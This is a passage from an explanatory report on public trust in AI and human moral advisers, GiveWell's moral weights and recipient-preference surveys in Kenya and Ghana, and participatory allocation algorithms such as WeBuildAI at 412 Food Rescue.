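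Selecting people for checks can still be unfair to them. Amsterdam tried a similar model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications for risk and passed the highest to staff. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that the model disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason, and that the city suspended it in 2025. Even an unbiased model would send some people with correct claims through a stressful review. The department would have to set another moral weight, which is how many of these people it should disturb to find one incorrect claim, and none of these surveys measured claimants' views on that.

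## Trust in advisers who recommend the greater good

An AI that allocates aid by expected value would have to recommend things that many people find morally uncomfortable, such as passing over someone nearby to help more people far away. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) tested how much people trust an adviser who makes such recommendations, and whether it matters if the adviser is an AI. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, committing to their main analyses before collecting the data.

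*Utilitarianism* is the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. It conflicts with ordinary morality in two ways. It permits *instrumental harm*, which means harming one person to save more people. It also requires *impartial beneficence*, which means counting everyone's welfare equally, with no extra weight for those close to us.

Allocating aid mostly involves impartial beneficence. An agency that funds programme B instead of A leaves 200 people without help, but it does not use their deaths to save anyone. Some decisions, such as New York's plan to take ventilators from patients already on them, come closer to instrumental harm. Someone who accepts one principle may well reject the other. According to research that Myers and Everett cite, support for the two is only weakly correlated among ordinary people. People who endorse instrumental harm tend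 to score higher on measures of psychopathy, while those who endorse impartial beneficence tend to show more concern for others.

### A malaria charity or a guide dog

The second study, with 1,030 people, is the most relevant to aid. In one dilemma, a man called Simon can give the money he has saved for charity to an effective malaria charity that works in distant countries, or to a fundraiser to get a guide dog for a child at his son's school. In another, an engineer called Janet can spend a week building houses as a volunteer or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. Each participant judged one of these and a dilemma about instrumental harm, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find the people hiding with it.

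Participants gave their own opinion, then read an adviser's recommendation and rated how trustworthy the adviser was, from 1 to 7. Half saw only human advisers and half only AI advisers, but both kinds gave the same reasons. One adviser told Simon to think of the greater good and save the lives of many children, and the other told him that he had special duties to people close to him.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
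|---|---|---|
| Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | 21.9% | 45% |
| Participants who favoured the other option | 66.9% | 47% |
| Unsure | 11.2% | 7.1% |
| Did people trust utilitarian advisers less? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they still do so after controlling for their own opinion? | No | Yes |

Participants were about twice as willing to endorse killing one person to save several as to endorse helping strangers before people close to them (impartial beneficence). The figures for impartial beneficence combine Simon's dilemma with Janet's, so they probably understate support for the malaria charity in Simon's. On a scale from −3 (help those close by) to 3 (help strangers), the average answer was −0.78 for Simon and −1.28 for Janet. Most people still leaned towards the guide dog, even though the malaria charity would save many lives and the dog would improve one.

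### Two separate penalties

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones, by about 0.4. The study found no significant interaction between the two, so the penalties seem simply to add up. An AI that recommended the greater good would score about 0.7 standard deviations lower on trust than a human who recommended the opposite. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary of the research, instead gives the impression that recommending the greater good hurts trust in an AI more than in a person, because it says that people trust AI advisers less "particularly" when their advice is utilitarian.

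The penalties also have different causes. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, the AI penalty remained, but the utilitarian penalty disappeared in the dilemmas about impartial beneficence (the remaining difference was −0.03, p = 0.861). The published table also lists a large test statistic that does not fit this p-value, but the text reports the difference as not significant. People apparently distrusted the adviser who recommended the malaria charity because they disagreed with the recommendation, rather than because they thought badly of anyone who would make it.

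A rough calculation from the published averages supports this. In the impartial dilemmas, the average participant favoured family and neighbours by 1.03 points, so they agreed with one adviser and disagreed with the other by that amount, a gap of about one standard deviation. Each additional standard deviation of agreement was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more trust, so disagreement alone could account for the whole trust penalty. In the dilemmas about instrumental harm, opinion was almost evenly split, and disagreement could account for only about half of the penalty.

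The rest of that penalty was larger for human advisers than for AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a machine to be utilitarian and so hold it against the machine less. They cite a study by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed an AI less than a human for sacrificing one person to save others. An AI might therefore be useful for raising options that a human adviser would be afraid to mention. But participants said they would blame a person more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, so an official who acted on the AI's suggestion could still be blamed.

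It is encouraging for an aid agency that impartial reasoning did not in itself reduce trust in an adviser. But the agency would still suffer the full loss of trust wherever most people disagreed with its choices. More accurate estimates might persuade people who doubt that the malaria charity works, but they would not persuade someone who accepts the numbers and still thinks Simon should help his son's schoolmate.

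### Why an AI's good advice looks like a fluke

Participants in the second study were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. The final study, with 377 people, tested this expectation in another way. In its scenario, a gunman has planted a bomb in an office and will call off the explosion only if an employee, James, kills a randomly chosen colleague. The researchers varied how many other people this would save, from five to about 1,000. They also replaced James with a woman, Julie, which should make no moral difference.

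Participants compared four advisers without knowing which were human. One always recommended the killing and another always opposed it. A third recommended it only when it would save 1,000 people, and a fourth only when Julie had to do it. After learning that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one who always recommended the killing as most likely to be an AI, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

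People had the most trust in the adviser who always opposed the killing. They had significantly less trust in the one who switched to supporting it when it would save 1,000 people, although they agreed with the two advisers' answers about equally often. This could be a problem for an expected-value allocator, because it has to change its recommendations when the numbers change, and some people may see that as a lack of principle.

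People may be more accepting of advisers who recommend the greater good when the decision is about supplies. The first study, with 1,008 people, included a dilemma about whether to divert oxygen in a damaged submarine from one unconscious person to several injured people on another level. Support for diverting it averaged 1.27 on a scale from −3 to 3, the highest for any utilitarian option in the first two studies. In this dilemma and a similar one about poisonous gas, people trusted the utilitarian adviser more than the one who refused, but they trusted the utilitarian adviser less once the researchers controlled for participants' own opinions.

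Myers and Everett also asked whether participants expected to agree with the adviser about a different kind of moral problem in future. The more they had agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again. With an AI, participants who had agreed more expected to agree less in future, as if its good advice had been a fluke. An AI allocator might therefore gain little general trust from a few popular decisions. But it would face the same kind of problem thousands of times, so people could judge it by its record on that problem, which participants in these studies could not do.

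Making an AI more intelligent may not overcome this suspicion. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral than a less intelligent one, but not more moral than humans.

### Leaders who gained trust by being impartial

Politicians can gain trust by endorsing impartial beneficence, the same principle that made people trust personal advisers less. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) recruited about 24,000 people in 22 countries in late 2020. Participants read about leaders who took sides in five real disputes about the pandemic. Two concerned impartial beneficence, asking whether a country should keep its medicines and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good. The researchers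 classed the other three, over lockdowns, compulsory tracking devices and the rationing of ventilators, as instrumental harm.

The researchers measured trust in two ways. Participants rated leaders from 1 to 7, and they voted on who should control a group's donation of $87.89 to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money.

| | Leader who took the utilitarian side | Leader who took the other side |
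|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence: average trust | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| Impartial beneficence: share of votes | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Instrumental harm: average trust | 3.35 | 4.95 |
| Instrumental harm: share of votes | 27.6% | 72.4% |

Participants trusted impartial leaders more even after adjustment for participants' own policy preferences. The votes are weaker evidence, because similar adjustments reduced the impartial leader's share to 50.4%, which is no advantage. In every country, utilitarian leaders did better on impartial beneficence than on instrumental harm. But none of the 22 countries is low-income, so the study provides little evidence about the people who most depend on humanitarian aid.

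The difference between politicians and personal advisers probably comes from their roles. In an earlier experiment that Everett and colleagues cite, participants judged people who put the greater good before personal ties to be worse friends but, in some cases, better political leaders. Simon's friends may expect him to care about his son's schoolmate, but few people want a health minister to send medicine to relatives. However, many think a government should put its own citizens first, which makes the result on sharing medicine more surprising.

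The ventilator dispute suggests that people may not always see aid allocation as impartial beneficence. 14.9% voted for a leader who would give younger and healthier patients priority for ventilators, compared with 61.1% for one who would share medicine with other countries. Both leaders wanted to send a scarce medical resource where it would do the most good, and neither proposed to attack anyone. But the ventilator leader's opponent promised everyone equal access and said that "we cannot abandon our most vulnerable in an effort to save more lives".

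Most people in the pandemic surveys favoured younger patients or those likelier to survive when choosing between individuals, but they may not want a leader who announces this as a policy, especially when the alternative is to treat everyone equally. In the colon cancer experiments, too, a test for the whole population was popular even though it saved fewer lives. An agency that passes over programme C's remote district could say it was showing impartial concern for every life. Its critics could equally say it had abandoned the poorest, and on this evidence their description would be much more damaging.

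### When people follow the AI anyway

People often take moral advice from AI even though they say they trust it less. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, asked 633 Americans, acting in an official role, to choose between a friend and a stranger when filling a job, deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or allotting the next place on a list for kidney transplants. The share who favoured the friend rose from 23% to 43% when a human adviser said that doing so was acceptable, and from 20% to 34% when an AI said it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

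In a later experiment, Krügel and colleagues told participants that the AI advising them imitated the moral judgements of convicted criminals. The AI still influenced them, whereas people ignored the same advice when it came from a human convict. Participants' willingness to follow the AI therefore did not show that they had good reason to trust it.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found something similar in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, which used everyday dilemmas about whether to act selfishly or help someone else. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers, but advice labelled as coming from an AI changed their judgements just as much. The AI's recommendations were no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and seemed to be less persuasive with absurd ones. If this carries over to aid, an agency that publishes sound reasons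 may not persuade many more people to accept its choices. It should still publish them, because people who lose by a decision need the reasons to challenge it.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had nearly 300 American adults rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. The participants did not know that the AI model GPT-4 had written half of them. Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* that the participants found GPT-4's answers more virtuous and trustworthy than those of college-educated adults. When asked afterwards, the participants could tell which answers came from the AI about 80% of the time.

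Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, measured how much knowing the source of ethical advice affects people's preference for it. They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas already answered in *The Ethicist*, an advice column in *The New York Times*. Before seeing any advice, participants preferred to consult an AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers with their sources and preferred the AI's in 46.8%. A third group read them without the sources and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

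The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to wording, because the first group said whom they would like to ask and the second said which answer was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question, so the seven-point gap between them is a cleaner measure of aversion to AI. The gap is small compared with the hostility people express in the abstract, but a public agency could not honestly remove it by hiding the source. The columns were also about private problems such as infidelity, where nobody had to ration anything.

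An AI's manner may also matter. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China each chat with a bot about personal stress for about six minutes. The bot was either warm and used emojis, or formal and efficient. It then responded to a moral dilemma by either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm.

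Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted the harm. Zhang thinks they may have read this as concern for saving lives rather than cold calculation. When the stakes were low, they generally trusted the warm bot more. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and feeling in the formal bot, particularly if it accepted the trade-off. An allocator that explained a refusal of food aid in a chatty, sympathetic tone might therefore make a worse impression than one that explained it soberly. However, the participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, and the study had no human adviser for comparison.

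### From a personal adviser to a public allocator

Simon's dilemma is a poor model of an aid agency's because an agency has no son to favour. It may instead be tempted to favour citizens of the donor country, a minister's home region or a crisis in the news. Donors choosing between charities are closer to Simon's position. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, where participants acted as officials, most chose the stranger over the friend even after an adviser told them that favouring the friend was acceptable. The 66.9% who preferred to help people close by would not necessarily want an agency to do the same.

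These experiments leave out the case that matters most here:

| | Recommends helping strangers where it does more good | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human as personal adviser | Loses trust, because most people disagree | Myers and Everett |
| AI as personal adviser | Loses as much again on top of the AI penalty | Myers and Everett |
| Human as political leader | Gains trust | Everett and colleagues |
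| AI as public allocator | Unknown | None of these studies |

If the AI penalty is the same in public life, and one standard deviation of trust is about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the penalty of 0.29 standard deviations is about 0.4 points. That is slightly less than the 0.5 points that leaders gained by being impartial, so people would trust an impartial AI about as much as a human leader who put citizens first. This estimate is crude because it combines different countries, years and questions, and it could easily be wrong in either direction. But it suggests that the choice of goal affects trust at least as much as the AI penalty does.

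People might also reasonably trust a system to advise officials and still deny that it has a legitimate right to decide. Simon can ignore the advice and buy the guide dog, but a family that an allocator turns down has no such choice. Participants in these studies had nothing to lose by their answers. A better experiment would attribute the same aid decision to either an AI or an official, then survey residents of both the district that got the money and the one that did not.

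## Charity rankings and the values of the people they serve

A donor in Simon's position, choosing between a malaria charity and a cause close to home, can already look up which charities do the most good per dollar. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches aid programmes and recommends the most cost-effective ones, directed $397 million to global health and development in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. Few funders come closer to allocating aid by explicit expected value. GiveWell's staff make the estimates, but an AI in their place would also have to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that reduce poverty.

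### Lives and income in one unit

GiveWell measures every benefit against the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. That counts as 1, and the moral weight of any other outcome is the number of such doublings it is worth. GiveWell (2025) gives these examples:

| Outcome | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
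| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a 40-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

To score a programme, staff multiply each outcome by its weight and add up the results. In one of GiveWell's simplified examples, a malaria programme that averts the deaths of 100 one-year-olds scores 100 × 127 = 12,700. Curing 100 children of clubfoot scores 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725. Here 0.237 is the severity of the condition, 50 is the number of years the benefit lasts, and 2.3 is the weight on a year of healthy life.

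Suppose that $100,000 spent on a malaria programme averts 20 deaths, and that the same sum spent on cash aid doubles 1,500 people's consumption for a year. If averting a death is worth 75 of these doublings, the two programmes score the same. If it is worth 50, the malaria programme scores 1,000 to cash aid's 1,500, so cash aid ranks higher. If it is worth 100, the malaria programme scores 2,000 and ranks higher.

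For several years GiveWell took its weights from its own employees. Some considered life expectancy or the grief a death causes, and others considered how much people of different ages earn for their families. By August 2019 the weights were 47 for a child under five and 85 for anyone older. With those weights, the malaria programme would have ranked below cash if it saved small children and above it if it saved adults. GiveWell conceded that its staff had limited insight into the lives of the people affected, and that the weights could shift from year to year as employees joined and left.

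### Asking people in Kenya and Ghana

In 2019 GiveWell funded IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to put these questions to people like those GiveWell's money helps. Interviewers surveyed 1,820 adults from poor households in Kenya and Ghana, who lived on roughly $1 a day. Fewer than half could read and write. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two main approaches.

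In the first, interviewers asked what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. They described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people who caught it over ten years, and a medicine that would save five of those 20. On average, respondents said they would pay $393 for it in instalments, adjusted for local prices, which is about half of what they consumed in a year. Dividing $393 by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives about $78,600 per death averted. The average for protecting a child under five was about 1.2 times as high.

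The second approach asked respondents to choose between spending programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six small children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers then varied the numbers. On average, respondents valued saving one more child as much as 91 transfers of $1,000. This estimate is very imprecise, and the answers are consistent with anything from about 5 to 178 transfers.

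In other questions in this part of the survey, respondents chose between saving groups of different ages, for example 300 children under five or 500 adults aged 19 to 40. If saving a child under five counts as 1, the estimated value of saving one person was 0.79 for those aged 5 to 18, 0.11 for those aged 19 to 40 and −0.71 for those over 40. The last figure is negative because many respondents chose the younger group no matter how many older people the other programme would save, and the statistical model could not represent such answers sensibly. Nobody in the interviews argued that saving a 50-year-old does harm, which is what the figure would mean if taken literally.

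The preference for the young is still striking because many respondents, whose average age was 40, were ranking people like themselves last. They said that older people had already had their chance at life, that small children were the weakest and that a child had more to contribute in future. GiveWell had thought poor communities might put adults first, because adults earn the income and care for the children.

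IDinsight converted the answers into moral weights, and GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) compares them with the weights of GiveWell's staff. The last two columns apply the weights to the invented malaria programme, which needs more than 1,500 to rank above cash.

| Source of the weights | Child under five | Older person | Score if it saves 20 children | Score if it saves 20 older people |
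|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 | 940 | 1,700 |
| Survey, what people would pay | 143 | 118 | 2,860 | 2,360 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 | 6,360 | 3,340 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Cash ranks first only under the staff's weights, and only when the malaria programme saves small children. But most of the people malaria programmes save are small children.

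### Answers that are hard to use

There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Only about 34% of respondents correctly identified 1 in 100 as a larger risk of death than 2 in 1,000, fewer than would be expected from guessing. The researchers excluded people who failed simpler tests, but even those who passed did not adjust their answers in proportion to the risk. In a pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a hypothetical vaccine that was 30 times as effective.

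Researchers calculate the value of a life by dividing the payment by the risk reduction. If the payment only doubles when the risk reduction is 30 times as large, the calculated value falls by a factor of 15. A weight of 143 would become about 10, and the cash programme would rank well ahead. The ranking of two real programmes could therefore depend on which vaccine the interviewer described. GiveWell suspects that surveys in rich countries have the same weakness.

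People may also have given the survey answers they thought sounded decent. In practice, people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests they value health much less than the survey indicated. But they may not know how well the medicine works, so what they buy isn't a reliable guide to their values either.

More people understood the choices between programmes, which didn't involve small probabilities. But 38% of respondents always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was 10,000 transfers of $1,000, a total of $10 million. Another 8% always chose cash, and 54% switched at some point. Always choosing to save the child was much more common in Ghana (52%) than in Kenya (24%).

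No finite moral weight can represent someone who will never trade a life for money. If the people who refused to trade valued a child's life at only $10 million, the most that interviewers offered, they alone would raise the average to at least $3.8 million. That is about 40 times IDinsight's estimate, which relied on each person's first three choices and left out the extreme offers. Using the median would limit these respondents' influence and give a finite value in Kenya, but not in Ghana, where the median respondent would accept no trade.

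People also refused for different reasons. Some said that life was sacred and that nobody could compare it with cash. This is an objection to the goal, much like the one that led to the rejection of Oregon's first list, on which enough small benefits could outweigh a life. Others doubted that the cash would reach families or that families would spend it well. Better information about cash programmes might change these doubters' minds, but not the minds of people who think life is sacred.

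GiveWell paid for another attempt in 2025. In pilots in Kenya and India, interviewers gave people time to think, asked them to explain the question back and rewarded them for certain kinds of answer. None of this made the answers more consistent, according to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. About a quarter of the Kenyans still said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life, almost the same share as six years earlier. Many respondents also refused to trade treatment for children's anaemia against cash, and nearly all refused to trade a young woman's access to family planning.

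These people probably weren't all confused, since the same pattern appeared six years apart and with better explanations. But they can't all have been expressing a belief in the sanctity of life, because anaemia is rarely fatal and family planning doesn't involve rescuing anyone. Many may dislike being asked to take a specific benefit away from someone in exchange for money. IDinsight now recommends going back to asking what people would pay, and suggests that future research let groups discuss their priorities.

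### Sixty per cent donors, ten per cent staff

After the 2019 survey, GiveWell set the weight of averting a death at any age at 100. For both age groups, this is close to halfway between the staff's weights and those based on what people said they would pay. GiveWell did not adopt the much higher figures from people's choices between programmes. It said the new weights had no major effect on the money it recommended for charities that year. IDinsight says that recipients' preferences pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities, but that effect could have come later.

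GiveWell still needed weights for particular ages, and the survey was too rough to provide them. It showed seven- and eight-year-olds as far more valuable than six- or nine-year-olds, for no apparent reason. In 2020 GiveWell therefore asked about 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save, then combined three sources, as GiveWell (2020) explains:

| Source | Share of the age weights | Stands for |
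|---|---|---|
| Survey of about 70 large donors | 60% | Donors |
| One employee's weights from 2018 | 10% | Staff |
| Years of life lost, a standard health measure | 30% | The survey in Kenya and Ghana |

Recipients had a nominal share of 30%, but their answers did not directly influence these age weights because GiveWell used a standard formula instead. The formula broadly resembled their answers, and GiveWell also valued it for its own sake. The survey did help set the ratio between lives and income, which GiveWell left almost unchanged. GiveWell wrote that it did not "really trust" the survey to give a coherent picture of what people wanted.

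GiveWell had practical reasons for relying on donors. They were quick to survey, they distinguished between newborns and one-year-olds, and GiveWell wanted its weights to make sense to the people who use its advice. But nearly all the donors surveyed were men, and GiveWell admits that the donors know little about the lives of the people its programmes reach. It had earlier found that donors were reluctant to give their own weights and preferred to defer to GiveWell.

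The donors' influence is clearest for newborns. Under the current weights, saving a newborn counts for 37% less than saving a five-year-old. If the weights were based on years of life lost, saving the newborn would count for slightly more. The survey in Kenya and Ghana had no separate question about newborns. A programme for newborns could therefore lose its funding because of the views of about 70 wealthy donors, without the parents it would have served having a chance to disagree.

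GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said on its podcast in June 2025 that the weights are "very much not true in an objective sense". GiveWell plans to use a lower cost-effectiveness bar for programmes that raise incomes, so that a donor who values income twice as much as its model does would consider the ones it funds as good as its health grants. Doubling the value of income would give the cash programme in the invented example a score of 3,000. The malaria programme would score 2,320 and rank below it if each death averted counted for 116, the ratio GiveWell used in early 2025 for children under five.

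This is a sensible way to handle moral uncertainty, since it spreads money across views that reasonable people hold instead of relying on one number. It also means the weights no longer fully determine the ranking, because staff decide how much money goes to the part of the budget with the lower bar.

When GiveWell funded the 2025 pilots, it estimated only a 15% chance that a full new survey would change the ratio of 116 by more than half (*IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, 2025). A smaller change could still matter, since a fall of 36% would make cash the better choice in the example. GiveWell appears to have published no newer set of weights by late 2026, and it writes on its blog that the basic ratio of 1 to 100 "continues to inform" its weights. It relies on these weights for a growing variety of programmes. In 2025 it directed $303 million, 71% of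 its funds, to programmes other than its established Top Charities (GiveWell, 2026).

### Choosing a charity like a restaurant

Most donors do not use rankings like GiveWell's. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 126 people how much various choices should depend on personal taste rather than objective measures. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant entirely personal, charity scored 4.9, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.7) and higher than choosing an investment (3.7) or a medical treatment (3.4).

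In another experiment, 401 people imagined putting $250 into either a charity or a stock, using a website known for extremely accurate ratings. Among the investors, 50.3% chose the top-rated stock, but only 32.2% of the donors chose the top-rated charity. Participants gave more weight to their personal preferences when choosing a charity. Doubts about whether charities can be rated don't explain the gap, because participants thought it slightly more possible to rate charities objectively than stocks.

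People are stricter with those who allocate money as part of their job. Berman and colleagues described a Mr Peterson who gave money to one department of a medical research centre, either as a private donor or as the centre's president. Participants rated the quality of his decision:

| Mr Peterson's role | Chose the most effective department | Chose the least effective department | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
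| Private donor | 5.56 | 4.83 | 0.73 |
| President of the centre | 5.65 | 3.89 | 1.76 |

When the president ignored effectiveness, approval fell more than twice as much as when the donor did. In a related experiment, participants also followed the ratings more closely when they imagined being president. These results are encouraging for a public allocator, because people who happily give to a local cause may still expect an official to follow the evidence. But the ratings in these experiments were about which research would help patients most, so participants didn't have to accept a disputed weighting of lives against incomes.

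Donors also misunderstand what their money can do. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found mistaken beliefs about disaster relief, overhead costs and the merits of local and foreign charities, and a lack of motivation to give effectively. People badly underestimate how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness. Americans typically guess that the most cost-effective charities for the world's poorest people achieve one and a half to two times as much per dollar as average ones, while the median expert estimate is 100 times.

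Correcting this belief helps, but less than one might expect. When Americans were told that the best charities were only 1.5 times as effective as average ones, 38% put all of a hypothetical $100 into the better of two similar charities. When told that the best were 100 times as effective, 56% did. The other 44% gave $40 to the average charity, which would waste about 40% of the good the money could do.

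The urge to divide a gift can also help effective charities. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, gave participants up to $100 to donate or keep, and carried out the decision of one person chosen at random. When participants had to choose between their favourite charity and a highly effective one, 17.7% chose the effective one. When they could also split the gift equally, 51.6% did so and 2.7% gave everything to the effective charity. The average amount given to the effective charity rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51, while total giving did not change.

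Effectiveness, and not just variety, made the split appealing. In another experiment, participants paired their favourite with one of three other charities, and 56% picked the one described as highly effective, while 21% picked the one described as popular. Caviola and Greene then built a donation website that added matching funds to split gifts and raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. About a third of donors were willing to contribute to the matching funds, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023).

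These results come mostly from Americans and may not hold elsewhere. Among Indian participants, 42.1% chose the effective charity outright, and letting them split their donation did not increase the amount that charity received.

### An AI that recommends charities

An AI model could give every donor a personal version of GiveWell's advice, but these experiments suggest that accuracy alone would not make people follow it. About two thirds of Berman and colleagues' donors did not choose the top-rated charity, although the scenario described the website as renowned for its accuracy. Donors would probably also trust an AI less, because people place less trust in moral advice from machines. Participants cared more about making their own decision when choosing a charity than when choosing an investment.

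An AI that began with the donor's favourite cause would meet less resistance. Donors do value effectiveness when they compare charities within a cause, such as two cancer charities, and an AI could easily help them with that. But the largest differences in effectiveness are between causes, so an AI that never questioned the donor's choice of cause would leave most of the possible good undone. Suggesting that donors split their donation between their favourite cause and a more effective one is a promising compromise, because they can add a cause without giving up their own.

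Jonathan Berman says in Association for Psychological Science's *The "Warm Glow" of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good* that comparing charities "kills the moment" and could reduce donations. If an AI moves a gift to a charity that does ten times as much good, the change is worthwhile even if the donor gives half as much, but if the comparison only discourages the donor into giving less to the same charity, the advice has done harm.

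An AI adviser would also spread its moral weights much more widely than a spreadsheet does. A donor who asks where $1,000 would do the most good might get the name of a malaria charity without learning that the answer depends on valuing a child's life at more than 75 doublings of income. GiveWell publishes a tool that lets readers change the weights. An AI could improve on this by asking donors a few questions and showing where their answers would change the recommendation, though many donors may again prefer to defer.

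### Does private money need anyone's permission?

GiveWell's donors could reply that they owe the public no say in how they give. The money is theirs, and they may lawfully spend it on guide dogs, an opera house or a boat. Nobody has a right to a particular stranger's gift, so a family that receives nothing hasn't been deprived of anything that belonged to it. It would be odd to require a public mandate from donors who choose carefully but not from those who choose on a whim. GiveWell also only gives advice, and donors who dislike its weights can ignore them.

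This is a strong defence of an individual donor, and the public seems to share the intuition behind it, since participants judged Mr Peterson leniently when the money was his own. It is a weaker defence of an organisation that steers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its choices can determine whether a district gets malaria drugs or cash, and the district's residents cannot vote it out. IDinsight writes that "prioritisation is power" and thinks that consulting recipients might make GiveWell one of the most democratic private foundations in the world. But GiveWell paid for IDinsight's research, so this is not a neutral judgement, and a system that gives donors' views 60% of the weight is not very democratic.

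Recipients can make two claims, and the reply about private money answers only the second. The first is that they know things donors do not, such as what an extra $1,000 does for a family or how a parent's death affects a village. A donor who wants to help people as much as possible has reason to listen, whoever owns the money. The second is that people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives, even when they have no special knowledge. A private donor can more plausibly reject that claim, but a government agency spending public money cannot, and neither can an AI working for it.

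A funder can consider recipients' values without following them completely. One that followed the survey literally would give almost nothing to people over 40, and one that followed the respondents who refused every trade would fund no cash aid as long as it could save another child. GiveWell argues that how far to defer to recipients depends on whether well-being consists in getting what one wants, and on whether one shares the moral reasoning behind their answers. That is reasonable, but it leaves GiveWell to decide which of the recipients' values count. Its position would be more convincing if GiveWell stated in advance which answers would change its weights and by how much.

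The survey also leaves open which recipients' values to follow. If IDinsight's conversion applies equally to both countries, the choices between programmes imply a weight of about 50 in Kenya and 700 in Ghana. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, but taken at face value they mean the hypothetical $100,000 would go to the cash programme in Kenya and the malaria programme in Ghana. Using a single average of 318 would fund the malaria programme in both countries, even though the Kenyans' own answers ranked it second.

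## Allocation rules built from stakeholders' choices

GiveWell asked recipients for their views, then decided for itself how much those views should count. A more radical approach lets the people concerned build the allocation rule. Researchers show each person pairs of possible recipients, ask which should come first, and fit a model that predicts that person's choices (*preference elicitation*). They then combine the models into one rule (*aggregation*). The method suits people who can't say how many years of doubled income a child's life is worth but can say which of two cases is more urgent.

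### A food charity's voting algorithm

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes handling more than 100 a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent helping people connected with the charity design an algorithm that would recommend recipients. The main conflict was between distance and need. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so keeping drives short favours better-off recipients.

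The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each judged 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations, which differed in travel time, neighbourhood poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and five other factors. A model then estimated how much weight each participant gave each factor, and scored an organisation by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding the results.

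Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen compared these rules with the model learned from their choices, and ten of them preferred the model. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the written rules 78%. The two methods could also produce different priorities for the same person. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but she gave more weight to travel time when choosing between pairs. She kept the learned model because she thought travel time mattered more in practice.

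For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a *Borda count* combines the rankings. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. The rankings below are invented:

| Recipient | Staff member | Recipient organisation | Volunteer | Points with equal votes | Points with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby shelter | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 111 |
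| Food pantry | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 108 |
| Distant after-school club | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 48 |

Each voter has a different favourite, so a vote on first choices alone would be a tie. The pantry wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. The final column uses the weights participants chose for the real algorithm: 46 for staff, 24 for recipient organisations and 19 for volunteers, with the other 11 going to donors. With those weights, the staff member's favourite wins.

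All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role, and most gave staff the largest share because staff understood the whole operation. There were only three staff members, so each had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation.

### Fairer shares and shorter drives

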